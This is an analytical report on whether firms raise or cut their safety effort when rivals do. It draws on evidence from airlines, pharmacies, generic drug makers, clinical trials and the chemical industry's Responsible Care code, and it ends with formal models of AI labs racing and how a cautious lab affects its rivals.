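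Airlines also check the safety of their partners. Under a code-share agreement, one airline sells seats on flights that another operates, so a crash can damage the seller's reputation. The seller therefore has good reason to inspect its partner, or even to pay for safety improvements there. Rose expected this scrutiny to make commuter airlines that shared codes with major airlines safer than others of their size.

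Rose's best evidence covers 1970 to 1980. Commuter airlines in the network of Allegheny, later USAir, were about as safe as jet airlines, while commuter airlines in general had far more accidents. Rose doubts that easier routes and better aircraft explain all of the difference. But Allegheny may have chosen partners that were already safe, so the comparison doesn't show that its oversight made them safer. Flying under a major airline's name doesn't guarantee safety either. Colgan Air was flying for Continental in 2009 when its plane crashed near Buffalo, killing everyone on board.

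A partner's audit also differs from the response that the slope describes. If Allegheny required a commuter airline to train its pilots better, the commuter airline had to comply to keep its contract, whether or not Allegheny had just improved its own training. An audit can therefore make a careless partner safer even if airlines would otherwise ignore each other's safety effort or free-ride on it. It may have no effect on a partner that already exceeds the standard.

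Cooperation can also replace some of an airline's own effort. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' main trade body, makes a standard safety audit a condition of membership. A member's partner airlines can rely on the result instead of each sending their own inspectors. The industry then spends less on inspections, perhaps without loss of safety. Airlines that pool data can also avoid investigating faults that others have already explained.

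The same data can lead airlines to spend more on fixing problems. Suppose three airlines each have one unexplained fault in the same warning system, and none considers it worth a costly repair. Once they see all three reports, they may all decide to pay for the repair. Each would then be raising its safety effort in response to information from its rivals, even if it had also cut its own investigations.

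Accident rates can't show which response was larger, because safety can improve whether total spending rises or falls. A researcher would need to know what each airline spent on inspections, training and repairs before and after it began sharing data, and compare the change with spending at airlines that had not yet joined. In 2013, Oster and colleagues listed company-level data on safety investment among the field's research opportunities.

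## Do drug makers follow one another on safety and quality?

Patients can rarely tell whether a pill contains the right dose, just as passengers can't see how well an airline maintains its aircraft. Drug companies still affect one another, but in different ways when they test a new drug, when they make and sell an approved one, and when a drug on sale turns out to be dangerous. The best evidence of firms matching a rival's quality comes from pharmacies rather than manufacturers.

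### Indian pharmacies with a new competitor

In 2010 the pharmacy chain MedPlus wanted to open shops in 18 neighbourhoods of Hyderabad but found suitable premises in only seven. Bennett and Yin (2014), in *The Market for High-Quality Medicine*, used this chance difference to study how independent pharmacies respond to a chain. They compared 100 independents in the 18 neighbourhoods and two similar ones, before the new shops opened and a year later.

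Shoppers posing as patients asked each pharmacy for a common antibiotic, either ciprofloxacin or amoxicillin, and let the pharmacist choose the brand. A laboratory in Delhi then checked whether the tablets contained 90% to 110% of the stated dose, dissolved properly and had a consistent weight.

At first, about 97% of samples passed in both groups of neighbourhoods. A year later, the pass rate was still about 97% near the new MedPlus shops but had fallen to 93% elsewhere. For brands from smaller manufacturers, where pharmacists have the most choice over quality and price, the gap was about 20 percentage points. Independents near MedPlus also cut the prices of these brands by about 12% relative to independents elsewhere.

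On average, drug quality at the pharmacies near MedPlus held steady rather than improving, while quality at the others fell. The weather probably caused that decline, since the share of shopping days hot and humid enough to damage drugs rose from 54% in the first year to 97% in the second. The result also depends on a small number of failed samples. In the neighbourhoods without a new MedPlus shop, only about 11 more of the roughly 260 second-year samples failed than if the pass rate had not changed. Bennett and Yin's tests suggest that the difference is unlikely to be chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

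Most of the relative gain among smaller brands came from better samples of the same manufacturers' drugs, not from switching to better manufacturers. UCLA Anderson Review's *Quality and Price*, which covers the version of the study published in 2019, reports that the independents had begun buying from fewer wholesalers. They had apparently become choosier about their suppliers, but had not installed air conditioning or hired better staff.

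This is close to grade 1 evidence, but a new shop also makes a market more competitive, and an effect of competition alone would be grade 4. The kind of competitor probably mattered more than the number, because a typical neighbourhood already had nearly 20 pharmacies within 500 metres of its centre, and ordinary pharmacies opened at the same rate in both groups. But MedPlus was about 6% cheaper than the independents it had not yet affected, so its new neighbours may have been reacting to its prices as much as to its quality. Its drugs passed the tests more often than those independents' drugs, though this difference could easily be chance. We therefore can't calculate a slope from the study.

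The direction of the response is still informative because theory allowed for the opposite. In Daughety and Reinganum's model, a firm that loses sales to a safer rival has less reason to invest in safety. Over two years, the number of customers stagnated at independents near MedPlus, while it grew by about a quarter at independents elsewhere. The independents near MedPlus could also have specialised in cheap, poor drugs and left the better ones to the chain. Bennett and Yin think these pharmacies kept their quality up because customers now had a good alternative nearby, so a pharmacy selling bad drugs would have lost more customers.

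Any matching may have been limited to the drugs themselves. Miller (2018) found that chain and independent pharmacies in India gave care that was in most respects similarly substandard for childhood diarrhoea and suspected tuberculosis. If chains advise patients no better than independents do, independents have no higher standard of advice to match.

### Generic drugs and hidden quality

Generic drugs are copies of brand-name drugs that other companies may sell once the original loses its protection from competition. US pharmacists can treat approved versions of the same drug as interchangeable, which lowers prices but removes most of the commercial reward for making the drugs well. Brookings' *When cheap becomes fragile* (2026), adapted from testimony to the US Senate, explains that insurers usually pay a pharmacy the same amount whichever manufacturer it buys from. The pharmacy therefore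 earns most by choosing the cheapest version. Four buying groups handle over 90% of retail generic purchases and press manufacturers for lower prices.

Manufacturers can save money by employing fewer quality staff or doing fewer audits and investigations. A generic production line may switch among 20 to 30 products in a year, and a careless changeover can leave traces of one drug in the next. According to Brookings, manufacturing quality problems caused 62% of US drug shortages between 2013 and 2017, and 46% in 2022.

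If quality is hidden, a manufacturer's effort on quality should not depend on what its rivals do (a slope of zero), as with hidden airline safety. Manufacturers may therefore all be neglecting quality independently, although people often call this a race to the bottom, which suggests that each one cuts quality because the others do.

However, prices can link manufacturers' decisions about quality. Suppose a bottle of pills costs $1.00 to make, and thorough quality checks cost another 20 cents. If one manufacturer skips the checks and sells bottles at $1.10, a careful rival that matches the price loses 10 cents on each. The rival has to skip checks too, give up the business or accept the loss. Supply contracts often require a manufacturer to match its competitors' discounts, so one firm's savings on quality can soon push down the prices others receive. Quality would then be a strategic complement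 when firms cut it. If a firm added checks, its rivals wouldn't necessarily follow, because they could take its orders instead.

Shortages may have the opposite effect. When a quality failure shuts one plant, the manufacturers still operating can sell more. Suppose a manufacturer earns $1 million in a normal year and $3 million when its only rival is shut. If the rival has a 20% chance of being shut, staying open is worth $1.4 million on average. If the rival halves that risk by taking more care, staying open is worth only $1.2 million, so the manufacturer has slightly less reason to prevent its own shutdown.

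In practice, this effect may be small. Contracts and government rebate rules limit price rises, and manufacturers of injectable drugs can take weeks to increase production. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also tends to be lenient with firms whose closure would cause a serious shortage. A manufacturer whose rivals have failed may therefore expect a lighter penalty for its own lapses, which weakens its incentive to stay careful.

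No study here measures which effect is larger. *Product competition, managerial discretion, and manufacturing recalls in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry* (Ball, Shah and Wowak, 2018; grade 4 evidence) instead examined the effect of competition on recalls. It covered 939 recalls by 64 firms from 2002 to 2014, according to *Extreme price competition in pharmaceutical industry may put patients at serious health risk* (Roddel, 2018). Firms facing more competition had more recalls for serious defects, which managers have little choice about, but fewer for minor problems such as small labelling errors, where managers have more choice.

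Together, the two results suggest that competition worsened manufacturing quality and made managers less willing to recall drugs voluntarily. A study that counted all recalls together might have missed both changes, because worse quality raises the total while reluctance to recall lowers it. But older generics often have many makers and low prices, so thin margins could explain some of the pattern even if firms weren't responding to particular rivals.

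Evidence from individual factories also points to differences in hidden quality. *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging* (Ball, 2025) describes a study that matched generics with the same active ingredient, form and route of administration. Versions made in India had over 50% more reports of serious harm than versions made in the United States (54%, according to the Committee), and the difference was greatest for older drugs. *Resilience of Global Supply Chains and Generic Drug Shortages* (Galdin, 2024) found that drugs whose production had moved to Asia were 56% more likely to run short than those made in the United States.

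AAM (2026), the generic manufacturers' trade association, disputes the figures on harm because the FDA says its reports of harm can't show how often side effects occur. The number of reports depends partly on how many people take a drug and how readily they or their doctors report problems. Ball replies that such flaws should affect matched drugs at random and so couldn't produce such a strong difference. That reply is reasonable for some errors, but less so if reporting habits differ between manufacturers.

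Inspections provide evidence independent of these reports. During an FDA trial of unannounced inspections in India, the odds of the worst result were nearly 250% higher than when the same plants had received notice. For example, if 10% of plants had received the worst result with notice, about 28% would have received it without notice. Some managers seem to have raised their standards, or hidden problems, only when they knew inspectors were coming. All this evidence suggests neglect, but it doesn't show how one manufacturer responds when another becomes more careful.

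### When a rival's drug trial fails

Drug companies watch each other's clinical trials closely. A rival's failed trial means one fewer competitor, but it may also mean that a similar drug won't work or will harm patients. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) studied which of these matters more, using 10,639 projects that entered mid-stage trials between 1997 and 2014. Each project was one drug being tested for one disease. Mid-stage trials are usually the first major test of whether a drug works and is safe in people with the disease.

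An example shows how the two effects work against each other. Suppose a firm must spend another $50 million on a project with a 30% chance of earning $200 million. Its expected gain is $10 million, so it continues. Then a rival's drug for the same disease fails, and the reduced competition raises the value of success to $240 million. If the rival's drug worked in a different way, the firm's chance of success is still 30%, and its expected gain rises to $22 million. But if both drugs act on the same biological target, the failure might cut the firm's chance to 20%. The firm would then expect to lose $2 million by continuing, so it should stop.

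Krieger compared how often firms abandoned projects in the six months after each kind of failure with how often they did so at other times.

| Failed rival's drug | Change in the rate at which firms abandoned their own projects |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same biological target | +109% |
| Different disease, same biological target | +17% |
| Same disease, different biological target | No significant change |

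Technical lessons therefore mattered more than reduced competition. But where few firms were developing drugs for a disease, the failure of one firm's drug made rivals working on a different kind of drug more likely to continue.

Two similar drugs might also fail at about the same time for the same biological reason, without either firm learning from the other, but this is unlikely to explain most of the effect. Krieger found no rise in abandoned projects before the rival's announcement, and the effect was similar for projects too young to have produced their own trial results.

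The response is large in relative terms, but firms abandoned only about 1.2% of projects in a typical quarter. Doubling that rate for six months would still leave about 95% of projects running. Some firms reacted more strongly. After Incyte announced in 2018 that its cancer drug epacadostat had failed, NewLink Genetics stopped a melanoma trial of a similar drug, and Bristol-Myers Squibb ended three of its own.

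This is grade 2 evidence because firms were responding to a rival's failure, not to more careful testing by the rival. Stopping a project is also an imperfect measure of safety effort. It can protect patients from a dangerous or useless drug, but it also saves money, and many drugs fail because they don't work, not because they are unsafe. Krieger estimates that learning from rivals led to 129 additional project closures and moved more than $2 billion of research spending elsewhere.

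Learning from a rival's trials can also lead a firm to do less testing of its own. If a rival's trial reveals liver damage, a firm with a similar drug might spend more to monitor its patients' livers closely, or it might drop the drug and save the cost of finishing its trial. Both responses may make patients safer, but only the first increases spending on safety. If the rival's trial finds no damage, the firm might be tempted to run fewer tests. Regulators limit this free-riding by requiring a new drug to have its own trials, but the law deliberately allows it for generics. Their makers rely on the original drug's trials and mainly have to show that their version is equivalent.

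Rivals' trials may also encourage firms to take more risks at the start. Firms with many competitors working on the same biological target were more likely to abandon their projects at any given time. Krieger thinks they were willing to test weaker candidates because they expected to learn from the others and could stop early. Firms showed little sign of delaying their own trials to wait for a rival's results. Waiting uses up time under patent, and firms that had entered trials first reacted at least as strongly as those that followed. AI labs may also learn from a rival's release, although patents don't put the same time pressure on them.

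### Tylenol, Vioxx and dangers after sale

In autumn 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking capsules of the painkiller Tylenol that someone had filled with cyanide. Johnson & Johnson, which made Tylenol, recalled about 31 million bottles and announced on 11 November that the capsules would return in packages with three seals. Other manufacturers soon added tamper-resistant packaging too.

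Drug makers had at least two reasons to adopt sealed packages besides imitating Johnson & Johnson. On 5 November, six days before the company's announcement, the FDA had issued a rule requiring them. Manufacturers also knew that a poisoner could have chosen any brand. We therefore can't tell how many firms would have copied Johnson & Johnson without the rule.

A second poisoning is a better test, though a very small one. In February 1986 a woman in New York State died after taking a poisoned Tylenol capsule, and Johnson & Johnson stopped selling non-prescription medicines in capsules. The FDA did not ban such capsules, and Bristol-Myers kept selling its painkiller Excedrin in them until June, when poisoned ones killed two people in Washington State. It then stopped selling non-prescription capsules too. Bristol-Myers seems to have responded more to poisonings involving its own product than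 to its rival's caution.

The withdrawal of Vioxx shows how a safety problem in one drug can also affect its competitors. Merck withdrew this arthritis painkiller in September 2004 after a trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Pfizer's Celebrex was an obvious replacement, but it acted on the same enzyme. In December another trial linked Celebrex to heart risks too, and Pfizer stopped advertising it to consumers. Celebrex's annual sales fell from about $3.3 billion in 2004 to about $1.7 billion in 2005. Pfizer also withdrew a related drug, Bextra, in April 2005 at the FDA's request, partly because it could cause severe skin reactions.

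The contagion effect was evidently stronger than the switching effect for Celebrex, though the new trial makes it hard to say how much of the fall was due to Vioxx. Pfizer later paid for a trial of about 24,000 patients that compared Celebrex with two older painkillers. This was a large safety effort after a rival's failure, but the FDA had required it, so it isn't good evidence that Pfizer was following Merck.

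Companies can also respond to a rival's recall with marketing. *Pharmaceutical Product Recalls* models a market in which a recall damages doctors' and patients' opinion of every similar drug. Competitors may promote the whole category to limit the damage and then change their sales effort to win market share. A drug company can therefore react strongly to a rival's safety problem without making its own products safer.

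### Can buyers see quality, and can they act on it?

Much of the neglect in generic manufacturing happens because buyers can't see quality, but the Indian pharmacies show that quality can matter even when buyers have only a rough idea of it. In Bennett and Yin's data, differences in tested quality explained only 8% of the variation between neighbourhoods in how good people thought their drugs were. Even so, people near the new MedPlus shops came to rate local brands more highly. Patients there could also choose between pharmacies a short walk apart, so a pharmacy could lose customers over even a weak impression of its quality.

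American patients have less choice over their generics. Ball proposes printing quality ratings on drug labels. In an experiment Ball describes, thousands of consumers and pharmacists clearly preferred a five-star drug made in India or China to a three-star drug made in the United States or Canada. Ball expects such ratings to push manufacturers to compete on quality as well as cost.

The experiment shows what people prefer when they can choose between versions of a drug, but pharmacy customers usually don't have that choice. Brookings points out that a pharmacy earns no more for stocking a five-star version, and that a patient who dislikes the version on offer may have to go without the drug. Hospitals' buying groups could already demand better information from manufacturers, but they have little financial reason to. Ratings would probably have more effect if insurers also paid pharmacies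 and hospitals for choosing reliable manufacturers.

Companies developing drugs can see when a rival ends a trial, and often why, and they respond even though no customer has bought anything. Generic manufacturers cannot see each other's quality checks as clearly, so they would find it hard to match a rival's extra care even if they wanted to.

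## Do chemical companies free-ride on one another's safety?

In December 1984 a toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The disaster damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the share of the US public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. People didn't distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant.

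Chemical companies therefore shared a reputation, which makes the industry a natural place to look for free-riding. It is also unusually easy to study. The industry responded to Bhopal with a voluntary code, Responsible Care, which some firms joined and most didn't, and the US government has collected figures on each plant's toxic emissions since 1987. Most of the studies compare plants inside and outside the code. They can show how joining affected a firm's safety, but they don't measure whether firms raise or cut their safety effort when their rivals do.

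### What Bhopal cost other chemical firms

*Environmental Disclosures, Regulatory Costs, and Changes in Firm Value* (Blacconiere and Patten, 1994) found that other chemical companies' share prices fell significantly after Union Carbide's 1984 leak in Bhopal. Firms that had disclosed more about the environment in their earlier financial reports lost less. Blacconiere and Patten think investors expected costly new regulation and took disclosure as a sign that a firm was preparing for it.

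Other US chemical firms' losses after the Bhopal disaster were small and brief. *Contagion Effects in the Chemical Industry Following the Bhopal Disaster* (Kalra, Henderson and Raines, 1995) compared Union Carbide with two groups of these firms. Those that used chemicals related to the Bhopal gas lost 1.9% of their value over five trading days, and the others lost 1.2%. Both groups had recovered by the twentieth trading day after the news, when Union Carbide was still down about 26%.

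Bhopal had a lasting effect on how investors reacted to accidents. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) studied 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed someone at a chemical plant or refinery. They tracked the share prices of other firms with chemical operations, from a sample of 735, for five days after each accident. The average accident cost other firms in the same branch of the industry about 0.3% of their value before Bhopal, and about 1.1% between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care.

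Over the whole period, the firm that had the accident lost only about 1%. Suppose a branch has fifty firms of equal size, and an accident costs the firm at fault 1% and each of the others 1.1%. The firm at fault then bears less than 2% of the total loss, so it has far less reason to prevent the accident than the industry does.

In Baniak and Grajzl's model, care is a strategic substitute when each further accident hurts the industry more than the last. The rise from 0.3% to 1.1% fits that assumption, though it is only grade 3 evidence. However, Bhopal was so much worse than an ordinary accident that we can't assume ordinary accidents also make the next one do more harm to the industry.

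### A code without inspectors

The Chemical Manufacturers Association (later the American Chemistry Council), the industry's main US trade body, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989. The programme dates from the mid-1980s, and by 2000 chemical industries in 45 countries had their own versions, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

Every member of the US association had to accept the code, which listed over 100 management practices. Managers had to assess the risks of accidents, write an emergency plan, train employees and inform the surrounding community. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, point out that the code didn't require any particular technology or level of performance. Firms also had to keep reducing their waste and emissions, but could decide by how much. King and Lenox note that a firm could have met this requirement by using less paper in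 its offices.

Enforcement was equally loose. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. The association could expel a firm that persistently ignored the code, but had never done so by the time of King and Lenox's study. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law was partly responsible, because it often limits how far an industry body can punish its members.

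About 130 of the roughly 1,500 US chemical firms belonged in 1990, and 160 in 1996. Members were mostly large and owned about a third of the plants. Firms with well-known names and firms that mainly made chemicals were also more likely to belong. Such firms have the most to lose from a bad industry reputation, so a company like Du Pont may gain from improving it even if others contribute nothing. Smaller firms could stay out and still benefit. Nash notes that many of a trade association's collective benefits, such as its lobbying, extend to nonmembers.

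Members also polluted more than other firms of similar size in the same line of business. Dirtier firms may have joined for protection, since after an accident they could cite the code as evidence that they had followed accepted practice. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses this problem of attracting the wrong members, along with free-riding and the temptation to neglect the code after joining. But members may have looked dirtier only because they reported their emissions more carefully.

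### Did members cut their pollution?

King and Lenox used government data on emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared plants with others of similar size that made similar products. Members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, but few firms joined or left during the period, so this test could easily have missed a real effect.

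The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributes this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, both of which affect members and non-members alike. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at about their earlier pace. Since members hadn't visibly increased their efforts on pollution, this doesn't show that non-members were matching them. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn the attention of campaigners and other outsiders to firms that hadn't joined.

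A simple comparison of members with non-members could understate the code's benefit if firms that struggled to reduce pollution were more likely to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this by using factors that influenced a firm's decision to join but shouldn't affect pollution at the plant they were studying. For example, local pressure on a Dow Chemical plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, but it wouldn't directly lead Dow to clean up a plant in Louisiana.

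Among 3,278 plants tracked from 1988 to 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% relative to comparable non-member plants. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of average cuts.

The size of this effect is uncertain. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* is an earlier version of the study with fewer plants. Its main estimate for air pollution per employee ranged from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase and was not statistically significant. The method assumes that cleaning up one plant doesn't make it much cheaper for the same firm to clean up another, although engineers can share what they learn. Still, neither version found that the code reduced pollution on average.

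These results fit the idea that some firms used membership as a substitute for reducing pollution. A firm that neglected the code was free-riding more on the code's good reputation than on its rivals' safety effort, because members as a group apparently made no extra effort to reduce pollution.

### Why accidents may have fallen when pollution didn't

The same two economists reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They examined 2,963 plants over the same years, 1988 to 2001, and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 member plants, a 69% reduction.

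In the raw figures, member plants had more accidents than non-member plants, at 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12. These figures come from a presentation of Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* and count only accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. The paper's finding that the code reduced accidents depends on its estimate that member plants were much more dangerous to begin with and would have had far more accidents without the code.

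| Type of accident | Estimated yearly rate per 100 member plants without the code | Estimated rate with the code |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 |
| Process-safety accidents and those involving violations related to the code | 6.70 | 0.95 |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 |

The accidents in the middle row are a subset of those in the top row, yet the estimates imply that without the code there would have been more accidents in the subset than in total. That is impossible, so at least one of the estimates must be far off. The reductions in the top two rows were significant only at the 10% level, and the reduction in fatal accidents wasn't significant.

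A different method, which matched member plants with similar non-member plants, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. That would be a fall of roughly 30% measured against the members' actual accident rate. This figure is more believable, though matching can't rule out unrecorded differences between the plants.

If both studies are right about the direction of change, the same code reduced accidents while members' pollution rose relative to that of comparable plants. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the difference to what each problem costs the firm. A serious accident destroys a company's own property, with an average loss of about $26 million by the figure they use, and can lead to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. Managers can also prevent some accidents just by paying more attention to safety, and workers have an interest in helping them.

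Routine emissions differ from explosions because many of the chemicals in the government's data were legal to release, and releasing them cost the firm little. Cutting emissions often requires new equipment or a redesigned production process, while most of the benefit goes to neighbours and to the industry's shared reputation. A firm can therefore free-ride on its rivals' emissions cuts while taking great care to avoid explosions, so a study of emissions could exaggerate how much chemical firms neglect safety in general.

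### Adding outside certification

Critics had long doubted that members followed the code. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that a campaign group, the Public Interest Research Group, telephoned 192 member plants in 1992 and asked nine questions about policies that the code required members to make public. Only 58% of the plants responded, and 17% of those answered every question. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information.

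In 2002 the association decided to require certification by independent auditors. The requirement took effect in 2005. Every member had to pass by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which cites a federal government report, King and Lenox's research helped bring about the reform.

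If members had neglected the code because nobody was checking, their safety should have improved once audits began. Two studies compared member and non-member plants before and after the change and found little sign of this. The published version of Li and colleagues' *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* covers 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 and reports no significant effect on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examines emissions from 821 plants over the same period and reports no statistically discernible effect on average.

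One possible reason is that the auditors certified management practices, so a plant could presumably pass without reducing its emissions. The law had also changed. According to Quality Digest, 87% of Responsible Care went beyond US regulation in 1988, but only 25% did by 2002. By then, non-members had to meet most of the same standards, so certification could add less.

The same change may explain why the code's apparent effect on accidents faded. In their 2014 draft, Li and colleagues found that members had no significant advantage over non-members between 1995 and 2010. They suggest that the code may have helped only in its early years, or that non-members caught up. If non-members caught up by copying members' methods, that would be evidence of strategic complementarity. But a federal rule on preventing chemical accidents that took effect in 1992 could have made non-members safer even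 if they learned nothing from members.

### Competition and ratings of other firms

*The effect of competition on toxic pollution releases* (Simon and Prince, 2016) used five years of data on thousands of plants in hundreds of industries and found that plants polluted less when they faced more competition. A plant's toxic releases fell by nearly 2% for each percentage point drop in a standard index of market concentration. For pollution, this is evidence against another reason chemical companies might neglect safety, which is that competition forces them to cut costs.

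Only part of this reduction came from safety effort. Simon and Prince found signs that plants facing more competition did more to control pollution and also produced less. A plant that loses half its orders to a new competitor may pollute less without spending anything on prevention. The study is grade 4 evidence on the level of pollution, not the slope.

Research on environmental ratings comes closer to measuring how firms respond to each other. Amanda Sharkey and Patricia Bromley studied thousands of public companies and found that ratings affected pollution both at the rated companies and among their peers, according to The Society Pages, a sociology website that describes the effect as peer pressure. But a rating is information about a peer, not a change in that peer's safety effort, so this is closer to grade 2 evidence. A company might cut pollution because it expects to be rated next,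 whether or not its peers have become cleaner.

### What a code can achieve when some members free-ride

Barnett and King defend Responsible Care on different grounds. They found that after the code began, an average accident no longer had a noticeable effect on other firms' share prices. Before the code, an accident at a member of the association hurt other firms' share prices by about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident at a non-member did, and afterwards by slightly less.

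Non-members gained as much protection as members did, so members were paying for something other firms could get for free. When Barnett and King added the time since the Bhopal disaster to their model, it had no significant effect, which suggests that the protection did not come from investors worrying less about Bhopal as the years passed.

They think the code worked mainly through communication. Members opened their plants to visitors, met local officials and coordinated their response when something went wrong. After touring an Exxon plant, one city manager said he no longer had the same fears about it, although he didn't expect the industry to be safe all the time. On this view, researchers who looked only for cleaner plants judged the code by the wrong standard.

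That is a good argument that the code protects the industry's reputation, but a weaker one that it protects the public. If better communication reduces the damage an accident does to other firms, those firms have less reason to press a careless rival to improve, so the code could reduce safety effort as well as contagion.

The code's defenders can also point to the methods that firms shared. The association held workshops on good practice and improved its emergency centre, which put firefighters and other responders in touch with chemical experts. Large firms helped small ones, and the code asked members to audit their suppliers and customers and train them where necessary. Once firms have learned a better method, they can use it even if another member free-rides. If these methods also spread to non-members, studies comparing members with non-members would underestimate the code's effect.

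Peer pressure may also have helped. At quarterly regional meetings, chief executives of leading firms pressed those who were falling behind. A theory by Dawson and Segerson predicts that enough firms will cut pollution to keep a voluntary code credible, even if the rest free-ride, because stricter regulation would follow if the code failed. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested this theory and found little support for it. The code significantly reduced pollution intensity for only about 1% of the observations of member plants, although plants that had been dirtier did somewhat better than cleaner ones.

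*Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, from the Tuck School of Business, reports that King still argues the world will need voluntary regulation because companies can act across borders where governments can't. He and Lenox concluded from the chemical industry that voluntary codes probably need informed outsiders who can punish firms for ignoring them. The same issue arises with AI labs' voluntary commitments.

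Their example of a stronger arrangement is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which US nuclear companies created after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The institute had fewer members than the chemical association, and regulation limited competition between them. It could also turn to a government regulator with the power to close a plant. It twice gave the regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

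## What do models of AI races predict when one lab becomes more cautious?

Formal models of AI races go back to 2016, when Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman described teams competing to build a powerful AI first when a disaster would hurt all of them. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that a team in their model can improve its chance of winning by cutting safety, which encourages its competitors to cut theirs.

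Firms that match a rival's cuts in safety effort might also match its increases. The models published in 2026 differ on this, partly because they define caution differently. A cautious lab may put less computing power into research, spend more on safety, release later, or pause, all of which count as safety effort. The models derive what a profit-maximising lab would do if their assumptions held, and they contain no data on how labs have responded to each other.

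### Slowing research when first place carries a prize

In Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, caution means putting a smaller share of computing power into research that makes AI more capable. Gan holds safety research at 5% of each lab's computing power, and customers get the rest. The labs race from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Lab n's payoff is

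e^(−average hazard) × e^(−rTn) × (Π·pn + B).

The first factor is the chance that no catastrophe happens on the way. The hazard is averaged over all the labs because a catastrophe at any one of them wipes out everyone's stake. Tn is the number of months lab n takes to arrive, and r is its monthly discount rate. B is the lab's enterprise value, which it keeps whoever wins, and Π is a commercial prize for one winner. The chance of winning comes from a logit contest:

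pn = e^(−κTn) / (the sum of e^(−κT) over all labs).

Here κ measures how much a head start matters. At Gan's value of 0.075, each year of head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by about 2.5.

If lab 2 slows down, everyone is more likely to survive, but this multiplies lab 1's payoff by the same factor whatever lab 1 does, so it gives lab 1 no reason to change speed. Lab 1's better chance of winning can change its choice. A head start shifts the odds most when a lab's chance is near one half, so a lab whose chance rises from a quarter towards a half gains more from each month it saves. But its expected winnings are also higher, and it would lose them all in a catastrophe, which makes speed less attractive.

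Gan shows that when all labs start at the same research share and one slows slightly, its rivals slow too if Π/B is greater than N(N−2), where N is the number of labs. If the ratio is smaller, they speed up.

| Number of labs | Π/B must exceed | Prize as a share of the industry's total value at that point | Rivals' response to a slight slowdown if Π/B is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | Slow down |
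| 3 | 3 | 1/2 | No change |
| 4 | 8 | 2/3 | Speed up |
| 5 | 15 | 3/4 | Speed up |

With two labs, each starts with an even chance of winning. The first effect vanishes at even odds, so any prize is enough to make caution a strategic complement, meaning that each lab becomes more cautious when the other does. This is harder to achieve with each additional lab. In Gan's calibration, four or five labs would already put the maximum 95% of their computing power into research, so they couldn't speed up further.

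The rivals' response also depends on how much the lab slows down. If one of three labs stops altogether, each of the other two has a one-in-two chance of winning instead of one in three. The formulas then imply that they slow down if the prize is worth more than B, whereas a slight slowdown has this effect only if the prize is worth more than three times B. If the prize is worth between B and three times B, rivals would speed up in response to a slight slowdown but slow down in response to a complete stop.

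### One careful lab out of three

Gan's main example has three labs and a prize worth three times B, which is exactly the threshold, so a slight slowdown by one lab has no effect on the others but a large one does. All three start with 50% of their computing power in research and a 75% risk of catastrophe.

| Careful lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab slows alone | Risk if all three adopt that share | Part of the common rule's gain achieved alone |
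|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

A common rule that maximised the labs' joint profit would set the research share at 0.06%. If only one lab cuts to that level, its rivals cut their share from 50% to 35%, or about 0.3 points for each point the careful lab gives up. If it cuts to 10%, they give up only 0.1 points per point. The response is smaller because rivals respond to how late the careful lab will arrive. By the model's formulas, cutting to 10% delays it by about 10 months, and cutting to 0.06% delays it by about 51 months.

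Most of the reduction in risk comes from the careful lab. If the rivals had stayed at 50%, the formulas give a risk of about 61%, so the careful lab's near-stop accounts for 14 of the 18 percentage points and the rivals' response for four. Each rival's payoff more than doubles, because the rivals are safer and have one fewer competitor. The careful lab's payoff falls by about a fifth, so a lab that cared only about its own profit wouldn't do this.

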